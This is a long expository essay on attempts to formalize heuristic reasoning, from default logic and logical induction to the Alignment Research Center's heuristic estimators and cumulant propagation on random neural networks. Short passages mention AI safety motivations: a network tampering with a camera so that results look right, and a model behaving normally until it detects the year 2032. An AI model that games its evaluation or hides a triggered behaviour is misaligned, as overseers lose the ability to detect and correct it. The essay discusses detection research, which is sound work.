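AI researchers went beyond deduction for a different reason, to model how people withdraw conclusions when they learn more. Someone who meets a colleague every Thursday will expect to do so this week, but will drop that expectation on hearing that the colleague is away. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because adding an axiom never removes a theorem. The conclusions of heuristic arguments must also be open to withdrawal. In 1980 researchers published three logics for default reasoning: John McCarthy's circumscription, Raymond Reiter's default logic, and a nonmonotonic logic by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle.

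They hoped to solve the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969. A logical description of an action must cover everything the action leaves unchanged. A description of eating breakfast, for example, must include the facts that it does not put people to sleep or change the colour of their walls. The natural solution is to assume by default that facts persist.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a short story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. The story needs four axioms:

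1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting kills the person, and the shot is abnormal with respect to the fact that the person is alive.
4. If a fact is true and an event is not abnormal with respect to it, the fact is still true after the event.

Circumscription keeps abnormality to a minimum. It rejects a version of events if another version has only some of the same abnormalities and no others, and it accepts a conclusion only if it holds in every remaining version. There must be at least one abnormality here. If nothing abnormal happens while the gun is being loaded or during the wait, the person is alive and the gun is loaded when the shot comes, and by axiom 3 the shot is abnormal. But two versions have exactly one abnormality each:

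| Version | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | What fails to persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Alive, loaded | Alive, loaded | Dead, loaded | Being alive, at the shot |
| Rival | Alive, loaded | Alive, unloaded | Alive, unloaded | Being loaded, during the wait |

In the rival version, the gun unloads itself for no reason. Neither version's abnormality includes the other's, so circumscription keeps both, and we can conclude only that the person is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in default logic and in McDermott's own logic, and it persisted when they represented time differently. Their revised paper appeared as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

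People reach the intended answer by working forwards in time, assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens unless it must. The rival answer comes from working backwards, where assuming that the shot is normal implies that the gun was unloaded. All three logics ignored the order of events. Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz soon proposed logics in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott replied that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", and that people had chosen this criterion because they already knew the right answer. The criterion also gives wrong answers to other problems. In 1986 Henry Kautz described a driver who parks a car and later finds it gone. If changes happen as late as possible, the car must have vanished just before the driver returned.

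In 1989 Baker and Ginsberg noted the flurry of responses and proposed another in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*. In their proposal, whether an event is abnormal may depend on the current facts but not on how they came about. Shooting someone with a loaded gun is therefore equally abnormal before and after the wait, so both versions must count this abnormality. The rival version adds a second abnormality without removing the first, so circumscription rules it out.

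Reiter largely avoided the problem in 1991 by giving each fact an axiom that lists every action that can make it true or false. If the lists are complete, ordinary deduction is enough to work out which facts an action changes. Related logics led to answer set programming, which engineers use for scheduling and configuration. Default reasoning therefore counts as partly formalized, because several exact systems work for particular tasks, but people still have to choose the right defaults for each.

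### Logical induction

Kolmogorov's axioms cannot handle uncertainty about whether a mathematical statement is true. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so its probability must be at least that of 1 + 1 = 2. Standard probability theory therefore requires certainty about every mathematical truth. I. J. Good recognised this problem by 1950.

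*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a theory without this defect. The researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and wanted a model of AI systems that reason about programs and about themselves. Their theory treats probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if true and nothing if false. On day n the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each share, while a slow process publishes more and more theorems.

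A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices whose orders for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n. Its holdings have a value under each way of labelling statements true or false that agrees with the theorems published so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

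For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, and a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either statement on its own.

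Self-reference could make it impossible to set prices, as with the statement "this statement's price today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy it whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

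The logical induction algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders and combines them into one, giving the kth trader with a loss limit of b dollars the weight 2^{−k−b}. Each day it searches for prices that limit the combined trader's gain to a tiny amount, chosen so that the total over all days is finite. No single trader can exploit the market, because if one could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too, since all the others together lose at most $2.

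Several theorems follow from the criterion alone:

- *Coherence.* Every price settles down to a limit, and the limits obey the laws of probability.
- *Learning ahead of proof.* Suppose a fast program lists theorems whose proofs take longer and longer to find. The price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long its proof. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these theorems too cheaply and waiting for the proofs.
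- *Statistical patterns.* If nobody can predict the digits of π efficiently, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to 10 percent.
- *Self-knowledge.* The market learns to price statements about its own current prices accurately, and to expect its later prices to be better.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that others had wanted from such a theory and prove versions of 12. They take the number of these properties that follow from their criterion as evidence for it. In *Market Logic I* (2025), Abram Demski points out that the theory gives no independent reason to accept classical logic or probability, because the rules for valuing shares already assume them.

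Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It works by brute force and cannot be directed towards a particular problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Its guarantees also concern only the long run. The market would still meet the criterion if all its prices for the first billion days were replaced with nonsense. There is also no general method for calculating how long to wait. Suppose one could calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which its price stays above any chosen level below 1. The price of an unprovable statement settles below 1, so it would eventually be too low after one of these deadlines. One could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching simultaneously for a proof and for such a price. Church and Turing showed that no procedure can decide this for every statement.

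Other researchers have used the theory to develop more theory. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends its approach to decisions, including bets on digits of π and games in which other players predict the agent. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the theory the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty and proposes another way to bet on statements nobody can settle. Kusum adapted the theory's definition of calibration to Solomonoff's predictor. Levine suggests using the theory for programs that read each other's code and must estimate what the other will do before they can prove it. Most entries in *Logical Induction*, the LessWrong forum's index of posts on the subject, are explanations or theoretical notes, and one from 2017 describes two major obstacles to using the theory for decisions. *AI Research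 Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve and no usable estimate of how much computing a task requires.

Logical induction does not formalize heuristic arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explains that a logical inductor relies on whichever methods have predicted well so far. It does not take an argument like the twin prime estimate as input.

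### How a definition can fail

| Kind of reasoning | Someone asks for a theory | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1666 | Frege's logic, 1879 | 213 years |
| Probability | 1900 | Kolmogorov's axioms, 1933 | 33 years |
| Computation | 1928 | Turing machines, 1936 | 8 years |
| Induction | 1950 | Open (Solomonoff's theory is uncomputable) | 76 years so far |
| Uncertainty about mathematics | 1950 | Partly formalized in 2016 | 66 years |
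| Default reasoning | 1969 | Partly formalized | 57 years so far |

The three successes took between 8 and 213 years, which is not obviously longer than single theorems took, such as Parisi's formula (27 years) or Lanford's theorem (103 years). But the starting dates are more arbitrary for theories than for single theorems. Probability took 279 years if we count from Pascal and Fermat. The figure of 8 years for computation is also misleading, because Hilbert's question made sense only after Frege and others had formalized proof.

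People agreed about nearly every example of a valid proof or a mechanical procedure before anyone had defined either, so they could test proposed definitions against those examples. They also agree on how the Yale shooting story ends, so that one example was enough to show that three logics were wrong. Goodman's example was more damaging, because people agree that the next emerald will be green but not on a rule that explains why.

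Unlike a conjecture, which is true or false, a definition can fit every agreed example and still be useless. Solomonoff's predictor and logical induction both have proved guarantees, but neither provides a number that anyone can use. Turing's definition of computation was useful at once because it let him answer Hilbert's question. Christiano and colleagues set out conditions for a heuristic estimator, and they try to avoid useless answers by requiring from the start that the estimator be an efficient program.

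## The Alignment Research Center's search for a general heuristic estimator

An efficient program can still return useless estimates, so Christiano and colleagues also listed properties that a good estimator should have. The estimator would take an expression X that defines a number and a set Π of arguments about X, written in a fixed formal language, and return a best guess, G(X | Π). It would not look for arguments itself, so its guess would be limited by the arguments people supplied.

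*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* illustrates the intended behaviour with the task of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, each of the 20 digits could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

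### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues wanted G to have the following properties:

1. *Constants.* G(c | Π) = c for every constant c.
2. *Linearity.* G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).
3. *Respect for proofs.* Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from going below 0, whatever other arguments Π contains.
4. *Irrelevant arguments.* Adding an argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate unchanged.
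5. *Repetition and order.* Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
6. *Presumption of independence.* If nothing in Π relates X to Y, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)G(Y | Π).

The fourth and sixth properties are informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it relates two quantities. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

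A simple candidate estimator violates linearity. It accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds as arguments, and it returns the midpoint between the best bounds proved so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The product AB is also 0 or 1, so its estimate is 1/2, although the presumption of independence would give 1/4. The products A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) also get 1/2, so the four estimates add up to 2. Linearity would require the estimator to return 2 for the sum of the products, but it returns 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and their sum is therefore provably 1.

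Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require every new argument to improve the estimate, because even a perfect reasoner can't guarantee that. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known, the best estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises it to 1. If B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse.

Someone who wants to mislead can exploit this. An example is the infinite sum of f(x)/x^{2/3} over x = 1, 2, 3, ..., where each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no visible pattern. If the signs behave like coin flips, the sum is finite with probability 1, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity. A dishonest advocate can therefore push the estimate as high as they like by computing only positive terms.

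Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. Suppose each f(x) is instead 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so the average is still 0. Two debaters take turns, one revealing the largest remaining positive term and the other the largest remaining negative one. The positive terms are rarer but larger, and each outweighs its negative counterpart by about 26 percent on average. The estimate goes to infinity even though the true sum is finite. Christiano and colleagues hoped that only badly behaved quantities cause this problem. They wrote that if it could arise for any quantity, it would call the whole project into question.

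They also proposed a test for any candidate estimator. Someone should be able to write the twin prime argument in the estimator's formal language so that the estimate is close to Hardy and Littlewood's and stays close whatever other arguments anyone adds. Because a designer could pass by building in the expected answers, the researchers planned to keep a large private collection of heuristic arguments for testing.

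### Cumulant propagation

The Alignment Research Center's best attempt at a general heuristic estimator covers only arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply random inputs. The inputs z₁, z₂, ... are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to estimate the circuit's average output.

The crudest method works through the circuit one gate at a time and records only an estimated mean for each. At each multiplication gate, it multiplies the means of the two inputs, as if they were independent. For the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so the estimate is 0. The true mean is 1, because z₂ appears in both factors and z₂² has mean 1.

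Recording covariances as well fixes this. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is exactly the error in estimating E[XY] as if X and Y were independent. The two factors here have covariance 1, so the corrected estimate is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

In a longer circuit, further gates multiply these products together, and one needs averages of products of three or more quantities. Cumulants extend covariance to this case. The third cumulant is

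κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

The third cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of E[XYZ] that their means and covariances do not account for, and higher cumulants follow the same pattern. Cumulant propagation sets every cumulant it does not track to zero. For two quantities, this is the ordinary presumption of independence. A circuit with a million gates has about half a trillion covariances and far more third cumulants. Nobody could track them all, so an argument in this system is a list of the cumulants worth tracking.

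Christiano and colleagues reported that tracking more cumulants usually improved the estimates, but they published no experiments. By their account the method has every property on their list except respect for proofs. For example, let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the argument tracks Cov(X, Y) = 0.9 and Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9 but not Cov(X, Z). The method sets the missing covariance to zero and calculates

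E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

A square cannot have a negative average. Two quantities so strongly correlated with Y must also be correlated with each other. The natural guess for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42 instead.

That guess comes from choosing the most random distribution that fits the known covariances. For higher cumulants, the same method can fail. If X has mean 0, variance 1, fourth cumulant 100, and third and fifth cumulants of zero, then setting the sixth to zero makes the average of (100X − X³)² less than −8,000, which is impossible because a square can't have a negative average. No most random distribution exists in this case. In other cases one exists, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to calculate with it.

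Replacing every negative estimate of a square with zero amounts to assuming that the untracked terms exactly cancel the tracked ones, and a simple version of the rule breaks linearity. Christiano and colleagues found the rule unacceptable and made finding a better algorithm their research priority.

### Unpredictable errors

Eric Neyman, who wrote the 2022 paper with two others, took a different approach to the problem in a 2024 doctoral thesis. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, the thesis gives an estimator for circuits of true-or-false values that has both linearity and respect for proofs. The estimator lists all the constraints these properties impose and uses linear programming to find estimates that satisfy them. But arguments with no useful information can change its answers. Linearity and respect for proofs were therefore not enough to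 single out a sensible estimator, so ARC looked for a further property.

The new idea was that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable from the arguments it already has. If one could predict that the next proof would probably raise the estimate, the estimate should already have been higher. Expected values in probability theory obey a rule of this kind, the law of iterated expectations, which the paper adapts in two ways.

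*Iterated estimation* requires that, whenever Π contains all the arguments in Π′,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the example of the 20 digits, the estimate with no arguments is 90. After a proof of the first digit, it will be between 85.5 and 94.5. Without that proof, the best estimate of the later estimate should still be 90.

*Error orthogonality* requires that, whenever Π contains all the arguments in Π₁ and Π₂,

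G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first factor is the error in estimating Y, and the second is an estimate of another quantity X that uses no more information than the estimate of Y. If the two were correlated, adding a multiple of the estimate of X could improve the estimate of Y.

Both conditions are awkward to use because they concern the estimator's guesses about its own output. A designer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for expressions of the form G(Y | Π), without making the estimator any more sensible. The conditions also don't determine the answers to simple problems, since even the simplest case involves the estimator's whole code.

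ARC therefore tried replacing the outer guess with a real average over a random collection of problems. An estimator is *accurate* with respect to a predictor X if its error times X averages to zero over the collection, so that adding a multiple of X would not reduce the average squared error. Linear regression on several simple predictors produces an estimator that is accurate with respect to all of them. Regression seemed a natural way to merge arguments, but ARC had difficulties with it on two test problems.

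The first problem was to estimate the average product of n normal variables with mean zero and known covariances. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs, where each way contributes the product of its covariances. Four variables have 3 such pairings and 20 have 654,729,075. A heuristic argument can add up some of the terms, and if they are well chosen, it can cover exponentially many of them with little computation. Merging two such partial sums by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share. Counting these is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody has an efficient method. ARC conjectured that no efficient way of merging the sums is exactly accurate. An approximate merge by random sampling works, but it can take exponentially long when the two sums are nearly the same.

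The second problem was estimating the permanent of a matrix. To calculate the permanent exactly, one picks an entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for every possible choice. Three presumptions of independence give three estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of all the entries. Regression merges these easily, but the merged estimate can be negative even when no entry of the matrix is. For example, if a 3 × 3 matrix contains a single 1 and eight 0s, its permanent is 0 and so are the row and column estimates. The third estimate is slightly positive, and regression gives it a negative weight, so the merged estimate is negative. A natural alternative is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the third, which avoids negative answers for matrices with no negative entries but is not accurate.

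There was also no principled way to choose the collection of problems. ARC's researchers concluded that accuracy could not replace the two original conditions, and they had no other satisfactory formal property to suggest. They proposed studying statistical models of a neural network's internal activity instead.

### The no-coincidence principle

Even a perfect estimator would need good arguments, and ARC had to assume that such arguments exist. One planned use was to detect when a network succeeds for an unusual reason. Researchers would first find arguments that explain why the network performs well in training. If the network later appeared to perform well on a new input, they would check whether the same arguments predicted this. If the arguments did not, the network might have done something unintended, such as tampering with a camera so that the picture looked right. The method would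 fail if the network's good performance in training had no explanation.

In 2023, the mathematician Timothy Gowers had taken up the related question of what makes mathematicians believe statements that nobody has proved. Part of his answer was a no-coincidence principle: whenever an "apparently outrageous coincidence" occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* cites this principle as an important motivation.

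Christiano and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2022, under the slogan "everything happens for a reason". They illustrate it with a pattern that Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853. Primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1, although one might expect an even split. The heuristic explanation is that the even split applies to primes and their powers together, suitably weighted. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so slightly more of the primes themselves must leave remainder 3.

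Christiano and colleagues thought that most well-studied patterns in mathematics have an explanation of this sort, and that a thorough search would probably find one for any other pattern within months or years. They based this on impression rather than a count, and by their own account Chebyshev's pattern went unexplained for many decades. They considered the consistency of strong axiom systems the best candidate for an exception. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost certainly would.

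The explanation also has to be short. If a circuit outputs 1 on every input, checking them all proves it, but Christiano and colleagues count this as a bad explanation because it replaces one surprising fact with a list of 2ⁿ facts that together are just as surprising.

In early 2025 Neyman published a version of the principle precise enough to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates can each be undone, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random function, each of these inputs would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so one would expect about 2ⁿ of them to do so. The chance that C satisfied P would be about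 e^{−2ⁿ}.

For n = 20, that is roughly e^{−1,000,000}. If each gate acts on three bits, there are fewer than e^{211,000} circuits with 10,000 gates, so it is extremely unlikely that even one of them has property P by luck. Any circuit that does have property P presumably has some structure that explains it.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program V, which reads a circuit C and a string π, such that:

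- if C has property P, V accepts C with some π whose length is at most polynomial in the size of C;
- for at least 99 percent of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

The string π serves as a heuristic argument. V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks P, as long as this is rare among random circuits. If V had to reject every circuit without P, π would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would imply that NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that every logical puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none, which most computer scientists doubt.

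The conjecture was open in early 2025. It would follow from NP = coNP, so refuting it outright would also prove that P ≠ NP. A refutation would more likely rest on an unproved assumption, such as one from cryptography. A proof would show that short explanations exist but not how to find them, which ARC also needs. Someone who deliberately scrambles a circuit can hide the reason for its behaviour, much as encryption hides a message. ARC hoped to avoid this difficulty by learning a network's explanation while the network is being trained.

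### The six-month forecast

In late 2022 Christiano expected significant progress on formalizing heuristic arguments within six months. The paper on iterated expectations appeared in October 2024, but Jacob Hilton of ARC, one of its authors, said it mostly covers work done in 2023. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what followed the forecast. It presents an appealing principle, two formal versions that are hard to use, and evidence against a third. ARC still had no estimator with the six properties. By 2025 it had made the general project a lower priority and turned to a narrower goal, matching the accuracy of random sampling.

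Christiano had predicted progress, not a solution, and learning that accuracy fails is progress of a kind, though it did not bring a working estimator visibly closer. A solution within six months would have been unusually quick, since even Turing's definition of computation took eight years.

### Criticisms and replies

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC in the spring of 2024, came away unconvinced by its basic idea of one formal system that would include both proofs and statistical reasoning. He thought the two were separate subjects and that ARC was forcing them together. The twin prime estimate uses both, but this is no more evidence for a combined theory than DNA is for a theory uniting chemistry with the study of information. He also accused ARC of defending a modest claim, that independence assumptions are useful, while pursuing a far more ambitious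 one.

In early 2025 Vaintrob partly withdrew this criticism after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the role of the no-coincidence principle. A circuit may output 0 on every input for a statistical reason. If its output depends on only three of the input bits, for example, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for it, and one of them always gives 0. The reason may also be a theorem. A circuit that outputs 1 only when it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis will always output 0 if the hypothesis is true. That was an open question when Vaintrob wrote, but Alpöge's proof has since settled it. A complete theory of why circuits behave as they do would have to cover both kinds of reason.

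Vaintrob now accepted that ARC had found an interesting class of questions and perhaps a missing theory. But wanting a theory that covers both kinds of reason does not show that one exists. Vaintrob still expected any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail, either because of Gödel's theorem or because cryptography can hide the reasons.

Vaintrob and Hilton had an earlier exchange, in late 2024, about how much ARC was building on this one idea. ARC had presented heuristic explanations as the foundation for several safety methods. Vaintrob thought only loose analogies supported this, and wanted more tests on real networks. For example, nobody at ARC had proposed independence assumptions suited to a network that generates the random-looking texture of a cat's fur.

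Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda since the work began and admitted to not having a full answer. Hilton said that, in hindsight, ARC had focused too much on one very specific conception of a heuristic explanation, and that its research had since become less specific. Hilton still defended the search for a mathematical account of explanation, arguing that attempts to describe networks in terms people can understand had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob replied that practical performance was the wrong test for a young science, since Darwin's theory was progress long before anyone used it to breed better crops.

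David Matolcsi made the more basic point that nobody has created a formal language for heuristic arguments. Cumulant propagation is a partial answer, because its lists of cumulants are formal arguments that a program can read. But they only describe relationships between the gates of a circuit, so they can't express the twin prime argument, which ARC had hoped an estimator would accept.

Matolcsi also worried about empirical regularities. A network's success at predicting text depends partly on facts about the world, such as which names are common, and no analysis of its weights could show that those facts are true. Researchers explaining that success must therefore take some observed patterns as given. But if they could take any pattern as given, they could include the network's good performance itself, and the explanation would be empty.

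Christiano and colleagues had noticed a similar danger in Cramér's model, which treats the primes as random. The model needs corrections, such as the one for divisibility by 2, but someone free to correct for any known property of the primes can reach whatever conclusion they like. Number theorists avoid this by judging case by case which corrections are reasonable. An estimator would need an exact rule for this.

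## The Alignment Research Center's attempt to match random sampling

The six properties that Christiano and colleagues listed in 2022 did not specify how accurate a heuristic estimator had to be. In 2025 ARC decided that an estimator that works from a system's internal structure should be at least as accurate as one that runs the system on random inputs for the same length of time. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) credits this narrower goal with most of ARC's progress that year. ARC has since met the goal for several kinds of random system, including simple neural networks with random weights, but not for trained networks.

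ARC is interested in rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer builds a detector that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, then trains the model to make a 1 less likely. The developer needs to estimate the probability of a 1, but random tests will almost never produce a 1 if catastrophes are rare enough. Suppose also that the detector returns 1 exactly when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take only about 3 million.

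The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If the second and third held whenever the first did, the three separate estimates would not change, but the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than their product.

### The matching sampling principle

Let M be an architecture, such as a type of neural network, and θ its parameters, such as the weights. The system M_θ takes a context c and a random input x and returns a number. One can think of c as a question about the system. The task is to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over x.

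An estimator G receives θ, c, a tolerance ε and an explanation π of the system's structure. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a fixed multiple of θ's length, such that for every ε:

1. G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run M_θ 1/ε² times.
2. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of a single run:
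   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions come from sampling. The average of N independent runs has a mean squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of one run, so 1/ε² runs give an error of ε²V. Sampling therefore meets both conditions without any explanation. The principle adds only the third condition, which depends on the term "mechanistic", and that term has no exact definition.

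The explanation π replaces the heuristic arguments of the 2022 proposal. It may be as long as the network and make no sense to a human reader, because only G has to use it. The context c rules out a trivial solution in which π is just the answer and G copies it. With c, there are normally far too many possible questions for π to list the answers, so π has to contain something that helps with all of them.

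Under the principle, π only has to exist. *Competing with sampling* adds a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm monitors training and builds π in about the time that training takes. If ARC could achieve this, explaining a network would roughly double the computation needed to train it, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding a catastrophe.

Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the best available account of "mechanistic". A mechanistic estimator never assumes that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Winer's example is the average of λ(i) over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where λ(i) is −1 for numbers with an odd count of prime factors and +1 for all others. Suppose someone adds up λ(i) for a million random values of i. A sampling estimator divides the total by a million, while a mechanistic estimator treats the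 values as independent with average zero, doesn't use these million to predict the rest, and so divides the total by 2³⁰. The mechanistic estimate is much better here, because sampling is typically off by about 0.001 and the true average is within 0.0001 of zero. If 60 percent of numbers had an even number of prime factors, sampling would detect it, but the mechanistic estimator would do so only if it were given a reason for the imbalance.

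ARC imposes this rule because training selects a model's parameters for good behaviour on the inputs people try. Hilton's example in *Low probability estimation* is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of earlier behaviour would reveal the problem, but the cause must be somewhere in the weights.

Neyman and colleagues argue for the principle with a circuit that takes 100 bits. A simple heuristic argument predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49 percent of the time, a difference that sampling can detect with about 10,000 runs. They reason that such a large gap cannot be chance. One possible cause is that several gates reuse the same inputs, in which case π can list the resulting correlations. Another is that only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. Then π specifies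 which bits matter, and G tries the combinations one by one. If it has time for only 512, it treats the rest as evenly split, which is still slightly better than sampling. The argument depends on the no-coincidence principle because it requires every gap to have a cause short enough to write down.

### Wide random networks

ARC's main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. The network takes n numbers, multiplies them by an n × n matrix of weights, and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. It does this in each of L hidden layers, then multiplies by one more matrix. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such a network with random weights when the inputs are independent standard normal numbers.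 The estimate needs no explanation π, because random weights have no structure for π to describe.

Their method is cumulant propagation, which ARC had proposed for arithmetic circuits in 2022. The version that tracks means and covariances works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariances.
2. At each matrix W, replace the list of means μ with Wμ and the table of covariances Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
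3. At each ReLU, treat every number as normally distributed. Calculate what its mean and variance become when negative values turn into zero. Multiply the covariance of each pair by the probability that the first number is positive and the probability that the second is.
4. After the last matrix, return the means.

Step 3 is approximate because the numbers are no longer exactly normal after the first ReLU. Versions that use more compute correct for this with cumulants of three or more numbers, up to some order K. The corrections shrink quickly in a random network of large width n. Each number is a sum of many small contributions, so it is close to normal, and the covariance of two different numbers in a layer is only about 1/√n. Wu and colleagues show that the mean squared error falls like 1/nᴷ as n grows.

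Getting this rate required working out which terms are small. Cumulants that involve the same number more than once do not shrink with width, so the method has to handle them separately, as step 3 does by calculating each variance exactly. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed depth, the method reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the method is faster by a factor of n. The theorem requires ε to be no larger than about 1/n and the function applied at each layer to be a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, but they expect the proof to extend to it. The guarantee is an average over random weights, so the method may fail for unusual networks.

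Others had been passing means and covariances through networks since at least 1999. The new parts are the extension to every order and the proof of how accurate it is. In less than four years, cumulant propagation went from a proposal with no published experiments to a method with a theorem about when it works, at least for one family of networks.

Measured gains depend heavily on depth. These are for ReLU networks of width 256:

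| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling at equal cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exact |
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with depth like (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 16 when K is 4, while sampling error does not grow with depth. At any fixed depth, the method still outperforms sampling if the network is wide enough. But nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling as depth increases without limit, or in a narrow network as the required accuracy keeps increasing.

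The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network with four hidden layers so that it returned 1 when a number exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, they estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. Sampling with that much computation would usually produce no such event, and for probabilities this small it is less accurate than guessing zero.

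### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on these methods. Entrants could use any method to estimate the average outputs of random MLPs within a fixed computing budget. ARC expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely. In a warm-up round with 8 hidden layers, the leading entries built on ARC's third-order method.

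In the first main phase, which used networks 256 wide with 32 hidden layers, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make cumulant propagation more competitive. They closed entries for that phase on 17 October.

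*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, explains some of what went wrong. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated means, and later layers do not reduce it. The improvement from tracking third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. Tracking only means and variances gave a mean squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling.

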